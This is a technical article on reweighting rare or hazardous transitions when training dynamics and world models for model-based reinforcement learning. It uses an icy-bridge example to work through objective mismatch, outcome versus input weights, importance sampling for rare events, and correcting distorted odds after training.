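# Reweighting rare or decision-critical transitions when training dynamics models

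## Why a model trained for likelihood can miss a rare hazard

A dynamics model is a learned function that takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability for each possible next state. Robots, simulated vehicles and game-playing programs use such models to compare actions before taking one. Reweighting makes some recorded examples count more than others during training. Engineers use it when a model is accurate on average but poor at the few moments a decision depends on, such as a skid or a collision.

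In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, a state describes the situation (position, speed, ice on the road), an action is what the agent does, and a transition is one recorded step: state, action, next state. A reward scores each step, and a cost is a negative reward. The agent stores its transitions in a replay buffer for later training. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that model-based algorithms share: collect transitions, update the model, update the policy (the rule that picks an action in each state), and repeat. Many systems plan at the moment of acting. A planner proposes many action sequences, runs each one through the model, adds up the predicted reward and carries out the start of the best sequence. When the model works on images, or on features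 that a network extracts from them, researchers usually call it a world model.

Most of these models learn by maximum likelihood. Write $p_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Training looks for the parameters that make the $N$ recorded next states as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

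The training objective sums the log-likelihood of every transition with equal weight and does not include reward. A step in which a vehicle crashes therefore counts as much as one in which a leaf blows past. Models that predict a single next state instead of a distribution are usually trained with mean squared error, the average squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, which also weights all transitions equally.

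### An icy bridge

Suppose a delivery vehicle can cross an icy bridge or go round. Crossing earns 1 more unit of reward. One crossing in a thousand ends in a skid, so a buffer with 10,000 recorded crossings holds about 10 skids. If a skid reduces the reward by 500 units, the expected reduction per crossing is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 units, which is less than the 1 unit gained, so the vehicle should cross. If a skid reduces the reward by 5,000 units, the expected reduction is 5 units and the vehicle should go round.

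Suppose a planner uses a learned model instead of the true skid rate. If the model leaves out the skid, the planner crosses under either penalty. If the model gives the skid a 5% probability, the expected loss from skidding is 25 units under the lower penalty and 250 under the higher one, so the planner never crosses. Each model gives the right answer under only one of the penalties, and more or less by luck. Crossing breaks even at a skid probability of 1/500 (0.2%) under the lower penalty and 1/5,000 (0.02%) under the higher one. To be right in both cases, a model's estimate has to fall between these two values, which range from a fifth of the true rate to twice the true rate.

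Likelihood is a crude training objective for this purpose. For each of four models, the table gives the planner's choice and how far the model's average log-likelihood per crossing falls below that of the best fit (in natural logarithms).

| Skid probability in the model | Choice if a skid costs 500 | Choice if a skid costs 5,000 | Log-likelihood lost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the true rate) | cross | go round | 0 |
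| 0.01% | cross | cross (wrong) | 0.0014 |
| 5% | go round (wrong) | go round | 0.046 |
| exactly 0 | cross | cross (wrong) | infinite |

Because the data contain ten skids, the training loss becomes infinite if the model gives skids a probability of exactly zero. But lowering the probability to 0.01% barely raises the loss, and that is enough to cause a bad decision. Suppose the same model also predicts the vehicle's speed after the crossing, using a normal distribution. Reducing its typical speed error by about 0.14% would offset the entire increase in loss. If the model cannot predict both perfectly, training will therefore favor a slightly more accurate speed prediction over the correct skid probability.

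Models that output a single best guess handle this worse, because they can't represent a skid as a separate outcome. The guess that minimizes squared error is the average outcome, which here is an ordinary crossing shifted a thousandth of the way towards a skid.

### Objective mismatch

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named and systematically studied the gap between what a model is trained for, predictive accuracy, and what people use it for, good decisions. Others had already proposed remedies, but by their account nobody had examined the problem itself in detail. They describe two optimizations that alternate without informing each other: one fits the model to the buffer by likelihood, and the other searches for the actions with the highest reward under the fitted model.

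The practice of fitting a model first and designing a controller afterwards comes from system identification, a branch of engineering. The separation is harmless there if test runs cover the whole space of states and actions, data are practically unlimited, and the resulting model holds everywhere. A learning agent breaks these assumptions by design, because it is meant to learn from little data and collects most of it along the routes it already tends to take.

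Lambert and colleagues tested how closely a model's likelihood tracks reward in two standard simulated tasks. In cartpole a cart balances a pole, and in half-cheetah a jointed body learns to run. They trained 1,000 cartpole models and 2,400 half-cheetah models with PETS, an algorithm that fits neural networks by likelihood and plans by searching over action sequences. For each model they averaged the reward over 10 trials and compared it with the model's log-likelihood on three kinds of data: expert trajectories, data that PETS had gathered while learning, and points spread over the whole space of states and actions.

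On expert trajectories, models with higher likelihood tended to earn higher reward. The trend weakened as the data covered more of the space, and the widest datasets showed no clear relation. Even on the expert half-cheetah data, the models fell into two clusters, which the paper attributes to an early failure from which the runner cannot recover.

They also tracked cartpole models through training. For the networks that predict a distribution, reward peaked at a very different epoch from the one with the lowest validation loss (the error on data held back from training). After 500 epochs, validation loss was still falling slowly but control had already deteriorated, so choosing the model with the lowest loss would have given a worse controller.

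One experiment started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and had a log-likelihood of 4.827. A gradient-free search changed only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to find a low reward while penalizing any drop in likelihood. The reward fell to 98, measured over 5 trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. The two models led to similar control sequences except around time step 25, where the small change in parameters changed the outcome.

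This establishes that bad models with excellent likelihood exist. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training finds them, since here someone went looking; for that, the spread among the 3,400 ordinary models is the better guide. Neither task contains a hazard like the skid, either. The mismatch in these experiments concerns which regions of the space a model describes well, and rare events inside a region are a special case that the experiments did not isolate. (The paper's own remedy, a weight that favours transitions near the optimal trajectory, belongs with the other weights taken from the value function or the policy.)

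### When the mismatch disappears

Likelihood is not a wrong objective in itself. Take one state and one action, and let $M$ be the true distribution over next states. With unlimited data, the average log-likelihood at that point is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}\left[\log p_\theta(s')\right] = -H(M) - \mathrm{KL}(M \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

where $H(M)$ is the entropy of the true outcome, a fixed quantity, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The best possible fit is therefore the truth. If the model is unrestricted, meaning that it can set its prediction at each state and action separately, it never has to give up accuracy in one place to gain it in another. With data on every state and action it recovers the whole of the true dynamics, the 0.1% skid included, and a planner that uses it chooses correctly at either price.

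Both bridge decisions can also be correct with limited data. Among 10,000 crossings, there would usually be between about 4 and 17 skids. An unrestricted model copies the observed rate, so it would estimate a skid probability between 0.04% and 0.17%, and both decisions are correct anywhere in that range. But with 1,000 crossings, there is a 37% chance that the buffer contains no skids.

A standard result, the simulation lemma, makes the same point for whole policies. In the version that Wei and colleagues quote, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most

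$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} \;+\; \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}$$

Here $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ bounds the model's average divergence from the truth on the recorded data, $\epsilon_\pi$ bounds the distance between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data, $\gamma$ is the discount factor on future reward, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty on any step. Driving the model's error to zero removes the left-hand term, and this is the formal argument for likelihood training. In large problems, however, the error may stay above zero even with infinite data, according to the survey, because the model's capacity is limited or its form is wrong. The penalty for a hazard makes $R_{\max}$ very large, so the same small average divergence allows a much larger error in the predicted return.

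The survey adds that, from a Bayesian point of view, learning from single steps loses nothing as long as the planner also accounts for its uncertainty about the model's parameters. Tracking that uncertainty is intractable in general, so this does not help much in practice.

What a restriction on the model can do is easiest to see in a proof by Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*. Their subject is software agents that must choose which of several machine-learning programs to run, but the construction is general. An agent picks between two actions. Action $k$ yields a reward bit that equals 1 with probability $q_k$, and also $d$ other bits, each equal to 1 with probability $m_k$, that have no bearing on the reward. The restriction is that the model must describe all $1+d$ bits of an action with one rate, $\theta_k$. Its expected log-likelihood is then

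$$(q_k + d\,m_k)\log\theta_k + (1 + d - q_k - d\,m_k)\log(1-\theta_k)$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best fit:

$$\hat\theta_k = \frac{q_k + d\,m_k}{1+d}$$

This is a plain average over $1+d$ bits, only one of which affects the reward. Suppose action 1 is the better one, so $q_1 > q_2$, while the irrelevant bits are more often 1 under action 2. The fitted model then ranks the worse action higher whenever $d(m_2 - m_1) > q_1 - q_2$. With $q = (0.8, 0.3)$, $m = (0.1, 0.9)$ and ten irrelevant bits, the fitted rates are 0.16 for the better action and 0.85 for the worse one. The agent therefore always picks the worse action, which lowers its expected reward by 0.5. More data cannot help, since these are the rates that infinite data would produce. The same family of models, fitted to the reward bit alone, gives rates of 0.8 and 0.3, which lead the agent to pick the better action.

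The same formula applied to the bridge produces both kinds of bad model from the same ten skids in the buffer. Suppose the model describes each crossing by ten yes-or-no facts, the skid and nine others that do not matter, and fits one rate for all ten. If the nine almost never occur, the fitted rate is 0.001/10, or 0.01%, and the planner crosses even when a skid costs 5,000. If each of the nine occurs in a tenth of crossings, the rate is (0.001 + 0.9)/10, about 9%, and the planner goes round even when a skid costs 500.

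This model is too crude for practical use. Neural networks share parameters between predictions more loosely, and the proof does not establish how large the effect is in a real network.

### Latent world models in 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns latent world models. These models compress each observation, typically an image, into a vector called the latent state, and predict the next vector instead of the next image. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted final latent state is close to that of a goal image. The training loss is again an average over recorded data.

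You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, show what the planner needs instead. Let $D(u)$ be the true final distance from the goal under plan $u$ and $\hat D(u)$ the predicted one. If no candidate's prediction is off by more than $g$, then the plan $\hat u$ with the lowest predicted distance is at most $2g$ worse than the best plan $u^*$:

$$D(\hat u) \le \hat D(\hat u) + g \le \hat D(u^*) + g \le D(u^*) + 2g$$

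The quantity $g$ is the largest error among the candidate plans. Many of those plans lead to states that the training data never covered, so an average over the data does not bound $g$. In experiments on PushT, a simulated pushing task, three training runs had similar validation losses, between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024, or almost none, while a score for accuracy on the states the planner can reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Three seeds are too few for these results to be conclusive.

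Planning also makes average accuracy less reassuring, because the search tends to favor plans that exploit the model's mistakes. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), a position paper, treats it as established that planners end up in regions where the model is too optimistic, so a better average does not prevent catastrophic failures there. A model that fails to predict the skid is too optimistic in this sense. Unlike the failures the paper describes, however, the skids are in the buffer, so a training weight can at least be applied to them.

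Several other papers from 2026 report the same dissociation:

- On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes validation loss and multi-step error that keep improving while the planner's return may rise, peak and then collapse.
- Of three checkpoints compared in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), the least accurate at one-step prediction was the best long-range planner, although accuracy did order them correctly at short range.
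- In one setting of the Reacher arm task, *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) found that halving a factor that scales the model's responses raised five-step error and improved success. Setting the factor to zero, however, raised error and cut success in all nine settings, so prediction error is hardly irrelevant.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 300 candidate action sequences from each starting state and splits the prediction error into a part common to all candidates and a part that distorts the differences between them. The common part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting the differences improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting the common part, even though it left more total error. In an extreme case, removing the term that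 keeps latent vectors spread out made the representation collapse. Because all states then looked nearly alike, the next one was easy to predict, and prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task.

In a separate study in the same paper, which executed the chosen actions, correcting the common part worked better on two tasks. New training objectives have not yet produced a confirmed gain in closed-loop success, meaning success when the planner acts and replans.

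*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) is the work closest to the skid example, though its world is much simpler: a small grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers in the state, six matter to the task and six are distractions. Adding noise to the distractions gave a model with a total error of 0.151 and 97% success, while adding it mostly to the relevant numbers gave almost the same total error, 0.152, but only 37% success. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers. Most of those models were artificial, however, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven learned ones by success.

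The information that mattered changed with the task. When a colour bit that had been a distraction began to determine which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard, the success rate of a model with noise on that bit fell from 97% to 82%. A model with slightly larger total error, whose errors were elsewhere, stayed at 97%.

A network trained on 12,000 transitions from random behaviour, in which the agent rarely picked up the key, had small average errors on every number in the state. At the pickup itself, where the "carrying" flag should jump to 1, it predicted 0.19. The door opens only above 0.5, so every imagined route through the wall failed, and the agent circled on the near side and never reached the goal. Yet the model's total error matched that of artificial models with 97% success. Only measuring the error at the pickup exposed the fault, so accuracy on rare hazards needs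 to be scored separately. The pickup was an opportunity rather than a hazard, but a model that misses a skid in the same way sends the vehicle onto the bridge.

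## What a weight changes in the fitted model

Skids make up about one crossing in a thousand in the vehicle's buffer, and the most direct way to make them count for more is to multiply the loss on each transition by a weight $w$ before adding up:

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(s_i, a_i, s'_i)\,\log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

A weight of 50 on skids and 1 on everything else has the same effect as putting 49 extra copies of each skid into the buffer. To find the model that this loss favors, take one state and one action, and let $M(s')$ again be the true probability of each next state. With unlimited data the weighted loss at that point is $-\sum_{s'} M(s')\,w(s')\log p_\theta(s')$. Write $Z$ for the average weight, $\sum_{s'} M(s')\,w(s')$. The products $M(s')\,w(s')/Z$ add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, $M_w$, and the loss becomes

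$$Z\left[H(M_w) + \mathrm{KL}(M_w \,\|\, p_\theta)\right]$$

As with the unweighted loss, the best fit is the distribution that brings the divergence to zero:

$$p^*(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{w(s,a,s')\,M(s' \mid s,a)}{\sum_{s''} w(s,a,s'')\,M(s'' \mid s,a)}$$

which is the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to 1.

### Weights that cancel and weights that do not

An input weight depends only on the state and action, so it is the same in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels. A sufficiently flexible model still predicts a skid probability of 0.1% when every crossing of the icy bridge, including the safe ones, is counted 50 times.

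An outcome weight depends on what happened next and does not cancel. If the hazard gets weight $k$ and every other outcome gets 1, the fitted odds of the hazard are $k$ times the true odds. The true odds of a skid are 1 to 999, so a weight of 50 makes them 50 to 999, a probability of about 4.8%. This is close to the 5% model from the bridge example, so when a skid costs 500 the planner does not cross, although it should. At that cost, any weight above about 2 pushes the estimate past the break-even rate of 0.2%. A weight of 999, which would balance skids and safe crossings, gives a skid probability of 50%.

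Models that output a single best guess shift similarly. Under weighted squared error, the predicted crossing lies 4.8% of the way towards a skid instead of 0.1%.

A weight can depend on the outcome even when that isn't obvious. Suppose the wheels slip briefly in 1% of crossings, one slip in ten turns into a skid, and no skid happens without a slip. An engineer flags the recordings that ended in a skid and gives every step in them a weight of 50. The steps before the skid look harmless, but they get the extra weight because of what happened later. The fitted model puts the chance of a slip at 5.6% and the chance that a slip becomes a skid at 85%, so the overall chance of a skid is the same 4.8%. If the engineer weights only the final step, from slip to skid, the chance of a slip stays at 1% and the overall chance of a skid is 0.85%, still more than four times the break-even rate.

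The same problem arises in scoring forecasts of extreme events. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast scores better on average than the true distribution. The log-likelihood is proper, but weighting it by outcome makes it improper. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains this with a result from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) that matches the formula above. The paper also simulates a perfect forecaster and an "extremist" whose forecasts are always 2.5 units too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. On the largest 5% of observations, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Scoring only the extremes is the limiting case of an outcome weight, and a model trained that way would learn to predict extreme outcomes everywhere.

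Some weighted scores stay proper. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes two variants of the log score. The conditional likelihood score evaluates a forecast only within a chosen set of outcomes and ignores the probability the forecast gave that set, so a model cannot learn from it how often skids occur. The censored likelihood score also evaluates the forecast in detail within the set, but for outcomes outside the set it uses only the total probability the forecast gave to landing there.

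If the censored score were the training loss in the bridge example, it would improve only with better predictions of the skid probability and of what happens in a skid. Better predictions of speed after an ordinary crossing would not change it, so a tiny gain in speed accuracy could no longer outweigh the skid. Adding the censored score to the ordinary log-likelihood shifts effort towards skids and leaves the true distribution as the best fit. However, the evidence for such scores comes from comparing forecasts, not training models, and it is mixed. Lerch and colleagues doubt that they improve on the plain log score, while *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) finds them useful when only one region of outcomes matters.

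### When capacity is short

Weights that depend only on the input cancel when the model can set its prediction for each input separately. For example, a vehicle might need 10 m to stop on dry road, which makes up 99% of the data, and 40 m on ice, which makes up 1%. A model with a separate constant for each surface predicts both distances exactly under any positive weights.

Now suppose the model has only one constant for both surfaces. Minimizing unweighted squared error sets it to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 40 = 10.3 m, with a mean squared error of 8.9 m². Weighting ice 99 times as much gives the two surfaces equal total weight and moves the constant to 25 m. The table adds two other weights, and its last column is computed on the original mix of surfaces.

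| Weight on ice | Predicted distance | Error on dry road | Error on ice | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 m | 0.3 m too long | 29.7 m too short | 8.9 |
| 10 | 12.8 m | 2.8 m too long | 27.2 m too short | 14.9 |
| 99 | 25 m | 15 m too long | 15 m too short | 225 |
| 1,000 | 37.3 m | 27.3 m too long | 2.7 m too short | 738 |

A weight of 99 halves the error on ice but raises the overall error about 25-fold. The vehicle would still hit an obstacle 30 m ahead on ice, because the prediction approaches 40 m only as the weight goes to infinity. Adding a second constant to the model would let it predict correctly on both surfaces.

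If black ice looks like wet tarmac in the camera image, a model that relies on that image can't separate the two, however much capacity it has. It is then limited in the same way as a model that fits a single constant, and a weight on icy stops works as an outcome weight. A model that predicts a distribution would give a 50% chance of a 40 m stop on every road that looks like this, when the true chance is 1%. Whether a weight is an input weight therefore depends on what the model receives as input, not on what the engineer knew when choosing it.

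Theory on covariate shift addresses the same problem. Under covariate shift, the inputs met in use are distributed differently from those in training, but each input still leads to the same distribution of outcomes. The standard correction weights each training example by the ratio of its input's density in use to its density in training. Shimodaira (2000), whose results *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) summarizes, showed that this matters when the model family does not contain the true distribution of outcomes given inputs. Maximizing unweighted likelihood then gives the best fit for the training inputs, which can be far from the best fit for the inputs met in use. If the family does contain the true distribution, the weights are unnecessary.

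Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved something stronger for parametric models that contain the truth. With enough data, no method beats plain likelihood in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Its extra loss on the target inputs grows at most like

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

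up to a logarithmic factor. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how much one example from the training inputs or the target inputs reveals about each parameter. For the model with two constants, if half of all future stops will be on ice, the trace is 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01, or about 50. If half of the training stops had been on ice too, it would be 2. The shortage of icy stops thus makes the bound 25 times larger, and no reweighting removes that penalty. More icy stops would.

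Weights can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the brakes respond after a short delay that is the same on both surfaces, and a model estimates the delay from 10,000 stops, 100 of them on ice. Giving each ice stop a weight of 99 makes the estimate as noisy as an unweighted one from 396 stops. Its standard error is about five times that of an unweighted estimate from all 10,000 stops, with no offsetting benefit.

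The main dispute is whether large networks can be treated as containing the true model. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to come close, and that weighting should not be the default. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* argues that models do have the wrong form in practice, and Ge and colleagues proved that weighted likelihood can be the best choice in that case. They also cite Ma and colleagues (2023), who proved that unweighted fitting is suboptimal for a broad class of nonparametric models.

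For a particular dynamics model the question has a fairly cheap test: train a second copy on icy stops alone. If it predicts held-out icy stops much better than the shared model does, the two surfaces are competing for capacity and an input weight can help. If it does no better, too few icy stops or too little information in the input is the likelier cause. (Large networks can also fail to respond to weights for reasons to do with how training proceeds.)

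### Oversampling and dividing the weight back out

Importance weighting uses a weight to undo a difference in sampling. Let $Q$ be a distribution that produces hazards more often than the true $M$. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the next state,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim M}\left[f(s')\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim Q}\left[\frac{M(s')}{Q(s')}\,f(s')\right]$$

provided that $Q$ gives some probability to every next state that $M$ allows. Put the model's loss in place of $f$ and the derivation above shows what happens to the fit. Examples drawn from $Q$ and weighted by $M/Q$ give a fitted distribution proportional to $Q \times M/Q$, which is $M$. The weight depends on the outcome, yet the probabilities come out right, because the sampling distorted them first by exactly the opposite factor.

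Suppose an engineer has a simulator of the bridge and can set the skid rate. At a rate of 50%, each simulated skid gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each safe crossing a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Say a skid costs 5,000 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2,000, so the expected cost per crossing is 5 units. Estimating that cost from 10,000 crossings simulated at the true rate gives a standard error of 1.7. Using 10,000 weighted crossings simulated at the 50% rate reduces it to 0.06. However, estimates about safe crossings now use about half as many examples.

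The gain comes entirely from training on thousands of new skids. Repeatedly sampling the same ten recorded skids from a fixed buffer, then dividing each one's loss by its sampling weight, adds no information about skids, although it can make individual training steps less noisy.

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, built a learning algorithm on this idea. In their setting, the next state comes from a rare-event distribution $g(s' \mid s)$ with a small probability $\varepsilon(s)$, and otherwise from an ordinary distribution $f(s' \mid s,a)$. They can change only the rare-event probability in the simulator, to some $\hat\varepsilon(s)$. They weight transitions into rare-event states by $\varepsilon/\hat\varepsilon$ and all others by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$. The algorithm learns the value of a fixed policy from these weighted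 transitions.

It also chooses the rate as it goes. It keeps a running estimate $T$ of how much rare events contribute to the value of a state and another, $U$, of how much normal transitions contribute, and sets

$$\hat\varepsilon = \frac{|T|}{|T| + |U|}$$

within limits that keep both kinds of transition occurring. On the bridge, when a skid costs 500, the contributions are about 0.5 and 1, so the algorithm would simulate skids in a third of crossings. At a cost of 5,000 it would simulate them in five sixths. The stakes decide how often the simulator produces skids, while the weights keep the estimated value tied to the true rate of 0.1%.

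The first test of the algorithm used small random environments with one rare-event state, reached with probability 0.001 and carrying an average reward of 10,000. The algorithm had lower error than standard temporal-difference learning, which updates the value of each state from the estimated value of the next, even though the standard method used 2,300 times as many transitions. It almost matched an older method that requires knowing and being able to change every transition probability.

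The larger test was a planning task where an agent builds a telecommunications network between ten North American cities. Each link fails about once every four years, and undelivered traffic is very expensive. Frank and colleagues put the chance of some failure on a given day at 0.00896 (nine independent links at the stated rate would give about 0.006), and the algorithm ended up simulating failures on 15.5% of days. Its estimates converged quickly, while the standard method's estimates had high variance and reached the same value only on longer runs.

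Two assumptions limit how far this carries over. First, the probability of the rare event must not depend on the action. This holds on the bridge if the skid rate is the same for every vehicle that has started to cross, but not if the driver's speed affects it. Second, the true rate must be known, because it is used to compute the weights. A dynamics model can therefore learn from this method what follows a skid, but not how often skids happen. Frank and colleagues thought that learning the rate from data was possible but probably difficult in practice.

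Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) extended the idea from evaluating a policy to improving one. Their method, OFFER, learns which settings of the simulated environment to oversample and corrects for the oversampling to keep the gradient estimates unbiased. It greatly outperformed earlier policy-gradient methods on tasks with significant rare events.

Besides oversampling, changing the estimator can reduce the noise. For finite Markov chains, *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* proves that least-squares temporal-difference learning can estimate very small quantities to a given relative accuracy far more efficiently than averaging over complete runs.

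### Repairing the odds after training

If someone has already trained with an outcome weight, the distortion is a known factor and arithmetic can remove it. Let $\tilde p$ be the fitted probability of the hazard and $p$ the corrected one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p}$$

In the bridge example, dividing the odds of 50 to 999 by the weight of 50 recovers the original odds of 1 to 999. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the equivalent formula for a classifier trained at one base rate and used at another. The proof assumes that only the base rate changed and that the distribution within each class stayed the same. Copying real skids satisfies this assumption, but adding simulated skids that are more violent than real ones violates it, and then no single factor corrects the odds.

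Measurements agree closely with the formula. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) fitted logistic regressions to simulated patients and to 3,369 women with ovarian tumors. They balanced the classes by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones, or interpolating new rare ones (SMOTE), then measured the calibration intercept, the constant one must add to the predicted log-odds to make them right on average. Full balancing multiplies the odds by the ratio of non-events to events, so the intercept should be minus the logarithm of that ratio.

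| Share of events in the original data | Intercept the formula predicts | Intercept measured after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (simulated) | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 19% (ovarian tumors) | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| 10% (simulated) | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% (simulated) | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Refitting only the intercept, on the original unbalanced data, brought the median in the simulations back to between −0.07 and 0.03. Balancing did not systematically improve the models' ability to rank patients by risk, and on the tumor data, lowering the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.192 found about as many malignancies as balancing did. Balanced models without a refitted intercept overstated the risk so much that, at thresholds of 0.3 or more, acting on them was worse than treating no one. Duplication and SMOTE also made predictions too extreme, which refitting the intercept does not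 correct.

These models were logistic regressions, and the simulated data also came from a logistic formula, so in the simulations the models had enough capacity and, in theory, weighting could not improve them. More flexible models may behave differently. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* summarizes work by Welvaars and colleagues, who found that resampling could improve apparent ranking for some machine-learning algorithms but often made them predict too many events.

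In neural networks, the same repair is called logit adjustment. The network computes a score, or logit, for each outcome, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Dividing the odds by $k$ means subtracting $\log k$ from the hazard's logit, which is 3.9 for a weight of 50. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) used the shift in the other direction in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*. They wanted a classifier that does equally well on rare and common classes, so they trained on the data as given and then subtracted a multiple of the log of each class's frequency from its logit.

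They also built the offset into the loss, and proved which combinations of weights and offsets lead to the same balanced classifier. The minimizer derived above shows that a model trained with skids weighted by $k$ recovers the true probabilities if $\log k$ is added to the skid logit during training but not at prediction time. The fitted scores with the offset match the distribution distorted by the weights, so the scores without it match the true one, and the extra weight does not inflate the predicted probability of a skid.

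The correction is exact only if the network has fitted its training distribution well. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption. Menon and colleagues note that networks often violate it, so they treat the size of the shift as a tunable parameter. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) adds that a model of limited capacity can behave as if the classes had different frequencies from those in its data, and proposes estimating these effective frequencies from the model's own predictions. A shift of exactly $\log 50$ may therefore be too large or too small.

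The alternative is to fit the shift on held-out, unweighted crossings (van den Goorbergh and colleagues fitted theirs on the training data), but the estimate is noisy when hazards are rare. With five held-out skids, its standard error is about 0.45 in log-odds, or a factor of 1.6 in the odds either way. That is tolerable on the bridge only because the two break-even rates differ by a factor of ten.

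### Caution in the model or in the costs

Some engineers deliberately overstate hazards to make a vehicle drive more carefully, for example by training its model to predict that skids are fifty times more likely than they are. Elkan's paper gives the precise conditions under which this works. If a fixed decision rule treats anything with a predicted probability above one half as dangerous, multiplying the number of harmless examples by $p^*/(1-p^*)$ makes the rule act at a true probability of $p^*$ instead. Weighting the hazards by the inverse is equivalent.

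If the penalty for a skid is 500, $p^*$ is 1/500 and the weight is 499. The model then predicts a skid probability of 33%, which is below one half, so the vehicle correctly crosses. If the penalty is 5,000, the weight is 4,999 and the model predicts 83%, so the vehicle correctly goes round.

However, the weight already accounts for the cost of a skid. A planner that multiplies the reported 33% by the skid's cost of 500 units counts that cost twice. It computes an expected loss of 167 units and avoids a bridge that it should cross. Most planners in model-based reinforcement learning multiply probabilities by costs, or average over sampled futures, which has the same effect. For these planners, an outcome weight left in the model adds a second, unstated penalty.

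Elkan advises training on the data as given and accounting for costs when making the decision. He was writing about the classifiers of the time, and found that rebalancing had little effect on Bayesian methods or the growth of decision trees. He noted that when some classes were rare, a standard pruning step, which simplifies a tree after training, often reduced the tree to a single node that always predicted the common class. Pruning restricts the model, and he preferred to fix the pruning rather than rebalance the data.

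A more general reason to keep probabilities undistorted is that the penalty may change. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) writes the log score as a weighted sum of the losses that a forecast causes at every possible decision threshold $c$, with weight proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$. A model trained on the log score is thus trained for all penalties at once. A threshold of 1/500 gets about 125 times the weight of a threshold of 1/2, whereas squared error on the probability weights all thresholds equally. If the penalty for a skid changes from 500 to 5,000, a model with undistorted probabilities needs no retraining.

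Anyone can undo the distortion by dividing the fitted odds by $k$, as long as someone recorded it. Errors remain if people forget to do this, or if the distortion has no single $k$. Focal loss has no single $k$ because its factor depends on the model's own prediction, so it shifts the odds by different amounts on different inputs. Distortions also add up over long plans. With a 0.1% hazard at each of 100 independent steps, the true chance of meeting at least one hazard is 9.5%. If the distorted model predicts 4.8% per step, that chance becomes 99%, and a planner can no longer distinguish a risky route from a normal one.

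The distortion can still be defended in some situations, such as when a planner samples only a few futures. If the planner draws 20 per plan and skids have a probability of 0.1%, it samples a skid in one plan out of fifty and otherwise plans as though skids did not exist. At 4.8%, it samples at least one in about 62% of plans. Importance weighting does this better by sampling skids at the raised rate and scaling their cost down, but it requires access to the planner's code.

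A buffer can also understate the hazard because its crossings date from a mild winter. Raising the odds to match a harder winter then corrects the base rate, as in Elkan's theorem, and the weight should equal the expected ratio of the harder winter's odds to the mild winter's.

Risk aversion is harder to judge. An operator may want to choose plans by their worst 2% of outcomes. Skids make up 5% of the worst 2% of crossings, so such an operator treats the bridge much as a planner with an outcome weight of 50 does, and deliberately declines a crossing that is worthwhile on average. In the planner, this preference is a visible number that applies to the plan as a whole. A weight in the training loss instead applies it separately at every step and to every later use of the model, including uses where nobody asked for caution.

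## When weighting changes little or nothing

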